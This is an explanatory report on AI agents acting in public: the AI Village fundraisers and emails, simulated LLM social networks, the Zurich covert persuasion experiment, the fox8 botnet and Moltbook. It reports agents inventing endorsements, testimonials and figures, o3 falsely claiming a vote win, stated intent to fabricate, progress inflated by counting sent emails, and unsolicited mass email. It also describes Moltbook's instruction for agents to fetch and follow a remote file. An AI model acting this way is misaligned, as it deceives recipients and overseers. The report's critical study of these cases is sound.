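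Some agents noticed that this wasn't working. Claude Opus 4.7 published six essays on ClawPrint for the fundraiser, then another admitting that donations hadn't moved in seven hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw that agents on these sites were talking in circles among themselves, and noted which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", and it kept a long list of forbidden threads to protect its sanity.

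At least one donor had a connection to the agent sites. A person with the username AliKelDev, who gave money near the end, turned out to be the human who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook. AI agents mostly have no money to give, but a few of the people behind them may read what the agents are reading, so promotion on these sites may still reach donors in a roundabout way.

### Fewer donors and smaller gifts

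The total fell by 74% from 2025 to 2026. There were fewer donors and the average gift was smaller, and the smaller gifts mattered more. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given the 2025 average of $76, they would have raised about $1,300. If the 26 donors of 2025 had given the 2026 average of $30, they would have raised $780.

The drop in donors could easily be chance. When people decide independently whether to give, the number of donors varies from one campaign to the next by roughly its square root, even if nothing important has changed. That is about 5 for a campaign with 26 donors and 4 for one with 17. The difference between two such campaigns varies by about 6.6, the square root of 26 plus 17, so a gap of nine is nothing unusual. (Some people may also have given to both charities in 2025, in which case there were fewer than 26 of them.)

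The fall in the average gift is larger, but one large gift in 2025 could explain much of it. If one donor that year gave $700, the other 25 averaged $51. The choice of charity might also have contributed. GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, recommended both of the 2025 charities, and this may have appealed to the kind of people who followed the Village.

### AI Digest's explanation

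Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to fewer people being excited to follow the agents. Donations in 2025 had come mainly from spectators. By 2026 spectators could no longer join the chat, and many people were using AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less of a curiosity.

This is probably right but incomplete. A viewer in 2025 could give an agent an idea and watch it try, which is a better reason to donate than a page of marketing. It also fits that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds of Twitter followers while GPT-5.4 had barely ten. But agents could still find an audience after the staff closed the chat in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 later gained 98 Substack subscribers in a week, although, according to the AI Village blog, the agents' audience often consisted of Village viewers.

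Tekofsky doesn't discuss the approval rule, which AI Digest itself had imposed, though the campaign page lists slow approvals among the obstacles. A rule that stops agents from bothering strangers will also stop some appeals that would have found a donor, even when it works as intended.

The agents had another problem besides the rule. Kozobarich accepts that they had trouble reaching people, but argues that they misjudged what was holding donations back. They worried that nobody would trust a campaign run by AIs, adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", and put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding people to click on them. More capable models could build these checks quickly and well, which may have made it easier to spend three weeks on them.

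The number of days the campaign ran may also have mattered. AI Digest wanted a similar number of running hours in both years, but the Village had gone from running two hours a day to four. At four hours a day, 66 hours takes about 17 weekdays, which would have left much less time for people to hear about the campaign, however much the agents produced each day.

The comparison therefore can't rank the models as fundraisers, as Tekofsky says. She calls the Village a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to a lab test. Each version of the campaign ran once, with one copy of each model and whatever that copy had in its memory. AI Digest also kept changing the software around the models, and its *AI Village dataset*, the public release of the logs, advises researchers to read the list of those changes before comparing periods. The two results do disprove the simple prediction that a team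 of stronger models will always raise more money.

Separating the causes would take simultaneous campaigns, some with older models and some with newer ones, some with the chat open and some with it closed. Each kind would need several campaigns, because a total that depends on about 20 donors can vary widely by chance. Even then, the campaigns couldn't reproduce the novelty of the first AI-run fundraiser. AI Digest could check spectator interest more easily by comparing the number of viewers with the number of donors in each year, to see whether people had stopped watching or had kept watching but stopped giving. Outsiders can't match donors to viewers because the public dataset leaves out viewer accounts.

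## False claims and unwanted messages from the AI Village

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's November 2025 review, that most of the messages contained errors or made-up claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

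Email isn't social media, but these messages belong with the agents' public posts because the same agents wrote them under the same names, often to promote the same kinds of project. People who followed an agent on Twitter or watched the Village had chosen to do so and could stop. But the charity workers and journalists who received emails had not chosen to hear from the agents, nor had the programmers who got thank-you notes from them at Christmas.

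### How a rejection became an endorsement

On 20 October, AI Digest told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking which benefits a person might qualify for, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 then joined it in promoting the tool to charities. Only Heifer International replied, turning the tool down in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

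Opus 4.1 understood its rejection, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, which it called "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. Kozobarich, who thinks the rejection was probably automated, says this supposed validation was then saved to memory as something all later outreach had to include.

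The mistake spread from one agent's reasoning to other agents' emails through the agents' notes, which now included the instruction to mention Heifer, so it came up again whenever one of them wrote to another charity.

The agents also exaggerated the claim over time. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another Village agent, o3, had run that test. Elsewhere, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tried the tool. Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which until then had seemed to Tekofsky the most truthful agent, wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Kozobarich quotes a message claiming that Heifer's teams were checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut their screening time by 90%. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood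 the rejection it received, but eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling of the four because it hadn't lost the facts while shortening its notes. Its memory still contained the rejection, next to Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. The model had both notes in its prompt and used the flattering one, so better record-keeping wouldn't have helped.

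### Invented teachers and testimonials

The second batch of emails makes it harder to blame Sonnet 4.5. From 3 November the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a copy of *Connections*, the New York Times word puzzle, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. These emails had the same problems, even though this time no agent had misread a letter and passed on the mistake.

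Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and usage figures. Sonnet 4.5 told the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had followed them "for years".

In the reasoning that accompanied one set of invented figures, the agent wrote only that it needed "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This suggests a simpler cause than a rumour spreading between agents. The models had read many promotional emails in training, and such emails usually mention happy users, so an agent writing one may invent an endorsement if it has none. The Heifer story would then have given the agents a name to attach to the endorsement.

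Most of the agents began accurately but started inventing things after five to ten emails, possibly because an agent working through a long list has its own recent emails in its prompt, so a small exaggeration in one becomes the starting point for the next. Tekofsky doesn't test this, but someone with the logs could do so by clearing an agent's recent history halfway down the list and checking whether its accuracy recovered.

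The late start also makes it risky to rank the models by honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively calls it the most honest agent in the Village. But the Claude agents were only beginning to make false claims after about seven emails. GPT-5, which also sent seven, had already invented endorsements.

### Why AI Digest avoids the word "lies"

Tekofsky reserves "lie" for a falsehood told on purpose. The clearest evidence of purpose would be an agent stating in its reasoning that it was going to deceive someone and then doing it. By November 2025, AI Digest had run 16 models in the Village and had noticed no cases of this. Tekofsky suggests that Opus 4.1's contradictory notes were "doublethink", meaning the model held two incompatible beliefs without noticing.

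Some of o3's other false statements began as placeholders. When it lacked a piece of information, it often made up something plausible, such as a username and password for a Twitter account it had failed to create. If its notes kept the placeholder but not the fact that it was fake, o3 would later treat it as real. This could happen without any intention to mislead. It's harder to excuse what o3 did after viewers voted on whether it should remain the team's leader. When asked for the results, it announced that it had won, but it hadn't checked them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes, and nine of the 13 were against o3.

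AI Digest later did a more systematic search, described in the AI Village blog's February 2026 review of 2025. It searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. The earlier statement that nobody had found a smoking gun is therefore out of date.

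Sixty-four in 109,000 summaries is about one in 1,700, but this doesn't measure how often the agents deceived people. Most of the summaries presumably concern clicking and typing, where there was nothing to lie about. The search could also find only intentions that an agent stated and a summary recorded. The same review lists the invented partnerships in the charity emails as false claims without stated intent, not as clear cases.

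Whether a model made a false claim by mistake or deliberately matters to anyone trying to fix it, because the two problems may need different training, but it made no difference to a charity deciding whether to trust the tool.

### The Christmas thank-you notes

On Monday 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, gave its ten agents the goal "do random acts of kindness" for the week. In his full message, printed in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he asked for as many acts as possible towards a variety of people and didn't suggest email. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

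Within minutes several agents had settled on thank-you notes, though Gemini 3 Pro planned to fix software bugs instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to write to people in AI and sent 24 emails on the first day. Claude Opus 4.5, which planned to write to the maintainers of open-source software, sent 11. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness.

The agents were counting sent emails, which were easier to verify than appreciation. They had developed a thorough routine called "Law M", in which an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked that the number in its Sent folder had gone up by one. AI Digest's account mentions one warm reply to a thank-you note, from the owner of a chair-caning business in Canada. By the rule in Binksmith's message, the score may have been closer to one than to 157.

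On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 thanked Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft at 10:14 am Pacific time and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, at 10:28. Its third recipient was Rob Pike, co-creator of the language Go and of UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on computers. The agent's messages to the group give the steps, in Universal Time (eight hours ahead of Pacific):

- 18:37: Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address. It took a change to Go's code on the software site GitHub and added ".patch" to the web address, which shows the author's email even if their profile hides it. It typed the address into Gmail before its session ended.
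- 18:39: it had added a subject line thanking Pike for "Decades of Unix Innovation".
- 18:42: it had typed six paragraphs about his career.
- 18:43: it had clicked Send, and its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a reply. He accused the people responsible of wrecking the planet and society with their spending on AI while "taking the time to have your vile machines thank me". He said he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

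Others objected too. The software developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people is not a kindness, and van Rossum wrote back "Stop." Hickey's *Thanks AI!* describes a similar email, signed by Claude Haiku 4.5, about Clojure, the programming language he created. He called the email "sycophantic blather" expressing "an emotion unfelt".

### What the public logs made it possible to establish

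Pike's post showed an email from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and some readers were outraged that Anthropic would send people such emails. By the next day, Willison (2025) had worked out what happened without help from AI Digest, and explained it in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

He couldn't find the email through the Village's replay page, but he noticed that his browser was downloading what looked like full transcripts of the agents' activity. He saved everything the page loaded and searched it for Pike's name. Then he had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pull out the relevant records and put them in order.

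The records gave details that were not visible in the email. They showed that AI Digest ran the agent and Anthropic had only made the model. They also showed how the agent found the address, what goal it was pursuing and who else it had written to. Most importantly, the agent went from finding the address to sending the email in about six minutes, and the records show no person approving the message.

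The timeline consists of the agent's own statements, and AI Digest advises researchers to treat those as claims and check them against the screenshots. Pike's copy of the email provides an independent check. It arrived at 5:43 am, which matches the logged time to the minute if he was 11 hours ahead of Universal Time, as Sydney is in summer.

The original records are also much better evidence than the AI-written summaries on the Village's website. According to the summary for the Christmas goal, Opus 4.5 found the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum at 18:10 on 25 December. That can't be right if van Rossum was answering the Christmas email, because Opus 4.5 didn't send it until 18:28. The summary also quotes an agent saying that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced on the 26th. The agents therefore probably found the complaints a day later, after he had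 already told them to stop. If so, the complaints didn't cause them to change course, although the summary's opening suggests they did. Similarly, according to AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal, the agents received no responses from charities, but the Heifer story began with two.

AI Digest has since offered researchers a nearly complete set of records, with about 1.14 million computer actions and 165,000 memory entries. Researchers can use these to trace a false claim from a letter to a note to an email, as Tekofsky did. But the release leaves out the exact prompts, so outsiders can't always tell what input a model had when it wrote something.

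Public logs also reduce the privacy of the people the agents contact. The email to Pike included a warning that conversations with the agent are published online by default, so a stranger who replied, even to complain, could end up in the logs. Willison had to redact the recipients' addresses before quoting from the logs, and AI Digest replaced some screenshots in the research release because they contained personal information.

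### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

AI Digest's November review had focused on whether the agents told the truth, which Willison thought missed the point. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them send unsolicited email to real people "without any human review". He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

The Pike email supports his view. Unlike the charity emails, it contained no invented partnerships or statistics, and Pike didn't complain that it misdescribed his career. Greater accuracy would not have reduced the offence, and a more efficient agent would have caused more.

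Binksmith replied that his team hadn't thought much about the question because the agents had emailed few people until recently. The agents had email accounts because AI Digest wanted to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the emails to have wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that the team should probably have acted when the agents began writing to charities. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes him defending the experiment as a valuable way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

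He is probably right about the time. If each of the 157 recipients spent a minute on their email, they lost about two and a half hours in total. But that calculation covers only one project, and Hickey was concerned about what happens when many people run agents like these. He expected the agents to flood the remaining ways that people communicate, and to make people suspicious of any message from someone not in the same room.

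The concession about timing matters more, because AI Digest published its review of the 300 emails on 21 November, a month before it asked ten agents with email accounts to be kind to as many people as possible. The AI Village blog says the spam happened "without human prompting". The agents did choose to send emails themselves, but a person wrote their goal, and its emphasis on quantity made something like this fairly likely.

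### The rule on unsolicited contact

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and AI Digest added the instruction to their prompts. The agents stopped sending such emails and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes after his first message, Binksmith extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, which would also have gone to strangers. The agents spent much of the day writing a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and building a web form for people to request help.

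Willison at first thought a written instruction was a weak solution, since AI Digest could have taken the email accounts away. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. As long as the agents can use the open web, any such rule depends partly on their willingness to follow it.

The ban later became the approval rule that the agents worked under during the 2026 fundraiser. Staff allow a message only if they expect it to provide "substantial value" to the recipient. This is the human review Willison had asked for. According to Binksmith, though, an agent whose request is rejected is only prompted not to go ahead, so the system still relies on the agent to obey.

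The rule seems to have held for cold email. Neither Kozobarich nor Tekofsky mentions a new wave of messages to strangers during that campaign. Comparing the agents' sent mail with their approved requests would give a firmer answer.

The boundary was less clear on GitHub. In March 2026, AI Digest asked the agents to make contact with AI agents outside the Village, which they may do without approval. Within half an hour, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), they had opened more than 20 issues on other agents' projects. An issue is a public message to whoever maintains a project, and that is often a person, even if the project is an AI agent. So the agents could follow the instruction to contact AIs and still end up in front of people who hadn't asked to hear from them. (They also reported opening some issues that turned out not to exist, and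 had to go back and check which ones were real.)

The rule covers only the agents that AI Digest runs. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which reproduces an unsolicited email from an AI agent with no apparent connection to the Village. The agent offered him "a small piece of field research" that he might like to link to. It had examined the sign-up forms of 257 servers on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network, and found eight with hidden tests for bots. One form included an instruction for bots to ignore the other questions and answer 24 + 24.

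## Simulated networks and undisclosed AI accounts

Several things changed at once on Chirper and between the AI Village's two fundraisers, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. In a simulation, a researcher can run the same agents twice and change only the feed.

Researchers also can't learn much from openly labelled accounts about how people respond when they don't know a model is writing to them. Rob Pike could see that his thank-you note came from an AI, and that was much of what angered him. To study responses to unlabelled accounts, researchers have to deceive people themselves or find someone who already does.

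### Hubs and the names of accounts

The usual explanation for hubs, the few accounts with vastly more connections than the rest, is preferential attachment, in which newcomers connect to accounts that are already popular, making them even more popular. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 agents would produce hubs this way. They added agents to a network one at a time and had each newcomer choose which existing agents to connect to.

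The agents' names biased the simulated network because GPT-3.5 picks some strings of characters more often than others, whatever they refer to. If it picks "K7" from a list twice as often as "Q2", the agent called K7 will collect connections early because of its name, and its popularity may then attract more. De Marzo and colleagues found that this bias could concentrate the network on a few agents to an extreme degree. Anyone who saw only the finished network might have mistaken the effect for ordinary preferential attachment.

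They fixed this by repeatedly renaming the agents, so that a preference for a name such as "K7" helped different agents at different times and averaged out over many rounds. The resulting network was scale-free, meaning that the share of agents with *d* connections was proportional to *d* raised to a negative power. The power was −1.93, so agents with ten times as many connections were about 85 times as rare. The textbook model of preferential attachment gives −3, which would make them 1,000 times as rare, so the GPT-3.5 network had more very large hubs than that model predicts. The paper gives both 2,000 and 2,500 agents as the network's final size.

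### 500 personas and three feeds

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare feeds on a mock version of Twitter. They based 500 personas on Twitter users who had answered a large American election survey, and the model added names, hobbies and personality traits. Some agents picked a news story from 1 July 2020 and posted it with a comment. Others then read their feeds and could like or reply to what they saw. Each run covered about a day of activity.

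The same personas used three feeds. The first showed each agent the most popular posts from the 30 accounts it followed, and the second showed the most popular posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked posts by the number of likes from members of the party opposed to the author's.

| Feed | Average toxicity | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
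| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Everybody | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

Törnberg and colleagues report an E–I index, which is cross-party interactions minus same-party ones, divided by the total. The percentages are converted from that index. For example, −0.70 means 15% of interactions crossed party lines.

In the feed that showed everybody's posts, agents replied to posts that provoked them. The replies counted as engagement and pushed those posts higher, where they provoked more agents. The bridging feed broke this loop because it promoted posts for likes from opponents, not for angry replies.

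The simulation's design explains some of the pattern. The researchers made agents more likely to follow others with similar politics, so the echo chamber in the first feed was built in. A feed that promotes posts with cross-party likes will also probably generate more of them. The fall in toxicity is more informative, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.07 is small, and the paper reports one figure per feed with no margin of error.

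### What later simulations changed

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let the agents choose whom to follow. They ran 500 personas on GPT-4o-mini for 10,000 steps, five times. About 92% of follows stayed within a political camp, and the most popular tenth of agents received 75–80% of all follows. With a bridging feed, that within-camp share fell only to 87%, and attention became slightly more concentrated.

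That is much less than one might have hoped after the 2023 result, though the tests differed. The 2025 feed promoted posts that software scored as empathetic or well reasoned, it affected only half of each timeline, and the outcome measured was follows instead of comments. Agents could well argue politely with opponents and still not follow them.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers and unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic set-up is a weak test of this, because half of every timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the agent didn't follow. When they replaced these with recent posts, the most-followed agent had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. So the feed caused much of the inequality.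 Their conclusion is better supported for political sorting, which the change of feed did not reduce.

Hubs appeared with other models too. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) found that every model they tried favoured well-connected agents. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more strongly than GPT-3.5 and produced networks close to a star, with most connections leading to one central agent. When choosing among members of real networks, the models usually gave more weight to similarity than to popularity. In a company's network, however, they favoured links between subordinates and managers.

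Later researchers haven't always separated the effects of a model's choices from those of the set-up. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports preferential attachment among 100 agents, but the software used was more likely to offer agents of a type that was already prominent. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) leaves renaming for future work, on the grounds that any bias from names was probably secondary.

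Details that look unimportant can change a simulation's outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents with fixed opinions and wrote the same personas either as bullet points or as prose. With GPT-5.2, switching the format changed assortativity (here, how much agents engaged with others of similar opinion) by 0.194, while changing the feed size changed it by 0.001. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the format made almost no difference, so researchers can't assume that a check on one model applies to another.

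Limiting agents' activity can also hide an effect. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), curated and chronological timelines produced similar amounts of activity when agents could take at most 12 actions at a time. With a limit of 20, the curated timeline produced 8% more activity than the chronological one.

Simulations can be checked by comparing them with people, but Larooij and Törnberg's review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that the field wasn't doing this enough. Li, Wertz and colleagues made such a comparison in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). Their 13,835 agents engaged more with news when the feed contained more of it, as human participants had in an earlier experiment.

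But the human comparison didn't cover the study's largest effect. Moving two added news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement with news about sevenfold, from 0.23 to 1.62 actions per step. The model received all 40 posts in one prompt, so the effect may come from how models process the start of a long text rather than from anything people do when they scroll.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

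On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, which creates a public record of who persuaded whom. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The people they were trying to persuade had not consented, the moderators didn't know, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

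The researchers created 34 accounts. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than a thousand comments. In some of them the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* describes a separate bot that scanned people's profiles to help tailor the replies.

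A language model wrote all the comments, but the researchers said they had checked each one for harm before posting it. Someone on the team must therefore have read the invented identities and approved them, so an unsupervised agent was not responsible.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after complaining to the university and asking it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said it had no power to stop the paper. The university also considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

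Reddit responded more harshly, banning the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds, in remarks quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action. The university then promised to investigate and review how it assesses such projects, and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

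### What the unpublished result is worth

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the widely repeated figure that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers had counted deltas, which posters use to publicly credit a comment. A poster who gave a delta may have had a lasting change of mind or may only have thought the argument was good.

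The invented identities make the figure harder to interpret. A poster arguing about sexual violence may concede to someone who claims to have survived it out of respect for the experience, not because of the reasoning. A human willing to lie could do the same, so a fair comparison would let both sides make things up, or neither.

The measured persuasiveness also depends on how the researchers treated the 21 shadowbanned accounts. A comment that nobody can see can't win a delta, so counting those comments would make the model look less persuasive than it was. Outsiders can't settle these questions because there is no published paper.

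The experiment still shows that AI comments could win deltas in a live forum from people who thought they were talking to a person, but it is weak evidence for any particular multiple. Comments written without personal information did nearly as well as tailored ones, which fits later work. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) summarises two large studies in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, some of them fabricated, rather than by tailoring the argument.

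The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosure would have made the study impractical, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about disclosure, since people may well respond differently when they know they are reading an AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on an archived copy of the forum without deceiving anyone. But an archive isn't a full substitute, because researchers can't use it to find out whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

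The defence fails for other reasons. The researchers could have asked the moderators, who had helped more than a dozen earlier research teams, without alerting every user. They also didn't need to have a model pose as a rape survivor to find out whether it can argue well. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias write in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there is "no question" the experiment was unethical. Gilbert also asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A forum for changing minds depends on that trust, and the university seems not to have considered this when it judged the risks to be minimal.

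### How error messages exposed the fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied covert AI accounts without running any. ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when it refused a request, and software that didn't check for refusals would post them as tweets. They searched Twitter for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. A hand check of 100 suggested that most belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

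The researchers identified 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named them fox8, after one of the addresses. The accounts posted stolen selfies, promoted cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to each other. Botometer, a standard bot-detection tool, rated nearly all of them as human. OpenAI's own text detector was little help in practice because it also flagged many ordinary accounts.

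The accounts had posted 1,205 self-revealing tweets, and 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. This doesn't mean most of the botnet's output was hateful, because ChatGPT would write something harmless, such as a cheerful remark about bitcoin, without giving the account away.

The search must have missed many AI accounts, because an operator could filter out the phrase or use a model that doesn't refuse. It would also have missed the Zurich accounts, because a person read every comment and would presumably have discarded any error message.

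The search probably undercounted even the fox8 botnet. All 1,140 accounts came from the 9,112 that had posted the phrase, so the search missed any member of the botnet that had never posted it. The accounts had posted it barely more than once each on average, which suggests that such posts were rare and that many other accounts had made none.

Assuming that every account was equally likely to slip and that slips happened at random gives a rough estimate of the botnet's size. With an average of λ slips per account, the share with at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and those accounts average λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) slips. Setting the second average to 1,205/1,140, or 1.06, gives a λ of about 0.11. Only about one account in nine would then have slipped, and the botnet would have had around 10,000 accounts. The estimate is fragile because Yang and Menczer collected at most 200 recent tweets per account. If they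 missed enough older slips for the true average among accounts that slipped to be 1.2, the estimate drops to about 3,600 accounts.

### Where the experiments and the Chirper crawls differ

In both the simulations and the crawls, language models connected with similar accounts and produced a few hubs, but the importance of those hubs varied. The newer models Papachristou and Yuan tested produced near-stars, networks in which almost every account links to one hub, whereas most of Chirper's clustering remained after its most central accounts were removed.

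This may be because the agents saw different things. Papachristou and Yuan showed each new agent the whole network, so it could always find the best-connected agent, while a Chirper agent saw about 20 posts, some of them random. Larooij and Törnberg's chronological feed greatly reduced inequality, which also suggests that what a site displays can matter as much as a model's tendencies.

Political sorting was stronger in the simulations than on Chirper. In Larooij and Törnberg's basic setup, only about 8% of follows linked agents from different political camps, while assortativity on Chirper was a modest 0.13. The simulated agents had political leanings written into their personas and posted about the news, whereas most Chirper agents had no clear leaning and wrote about topics like cats and music, so they had less to sort by.

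Abusive comments on Chirper were more common under abusive posts, but aggressive agents may have sought those posts out. Unlike the crawls, Törnberg and colleagues' simulations used the same personas with every feed, so a different mix of characters can't explain the rise in toxicity from 0.09 to 0.13. The rise could still be partly chance, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists toxic behaviour among the things that simulations have trouble reproducing.

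De Marzo and colleagues' result also raises the possibility that some of Chirper's hubs became popular partly because the models tended to pick their usernames. The studies of Chirper didn't examine this. A researcher could test it by showing one of Chirper's models random lists of usernames, with no posts or follower counts, and checking whether it picks the hubs more often than chance.

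## Which lessons held on the agent-only forums of 2026

Moltbook, the best-known agent-only forum, had the same rule as Chirper about who could post, but its agents were very different. Chirper's own software ran every agent on the site and gave it a short menu of actions. Moltbook's agents ran on software that their owners had installed, and many also worked as personal assistants with access to email, calendars and files. Lessons from the earlier cases about people and money were likely to carry over more easily than lessons about how a particular site behaved.

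### Moltbook, OpenClaw and the heartbeat

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with topic communities called submolts. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that connects a language model such as Claude to the owner's messaging apps and anything else the owner allows.

Both the owner and the site influence what an agent posts. The owner can describe the agent's personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies another file that suggests subjects, such as a task the agent helped its human with that day. The agent also has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at regular intervals to work through a list of tasks. Moltbook's instructions, which Willison quotes, had the agent add a task to that list, which was to fetch a file from Moltbook's website "and follow it" if at least four hours had passed since its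 last visit.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), Meta praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents, so it may have wanted the directory more than the conversations. Moltbook was still running in late 2026. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents and described 206,839 of them as human-verified.

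### Telling a timer from a person

The earlier cases suggest asking who triggered a post before treating it as the model's own idea. On Moltbook, outside observers could look for evidence in the timing of posts. An agent triggered by the heartbeat timer should post at regular intervals, unlike one that a person prompts whenever something comes to mind. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used this difference to classify the agents behind 91,792 posts.

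The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 95, 11 and 240 minutes have a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of about 95, so it is about 1.10. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. Five days later, Li published a revised version with more data and quite different results.

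| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents that had posted | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the shift to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The higher minimum number of posts probably also contributed. Three posts have only two gaps, which can easily be similar by chance. An agent that posted three times at random moments would have a 35% to 50% chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas Li used.

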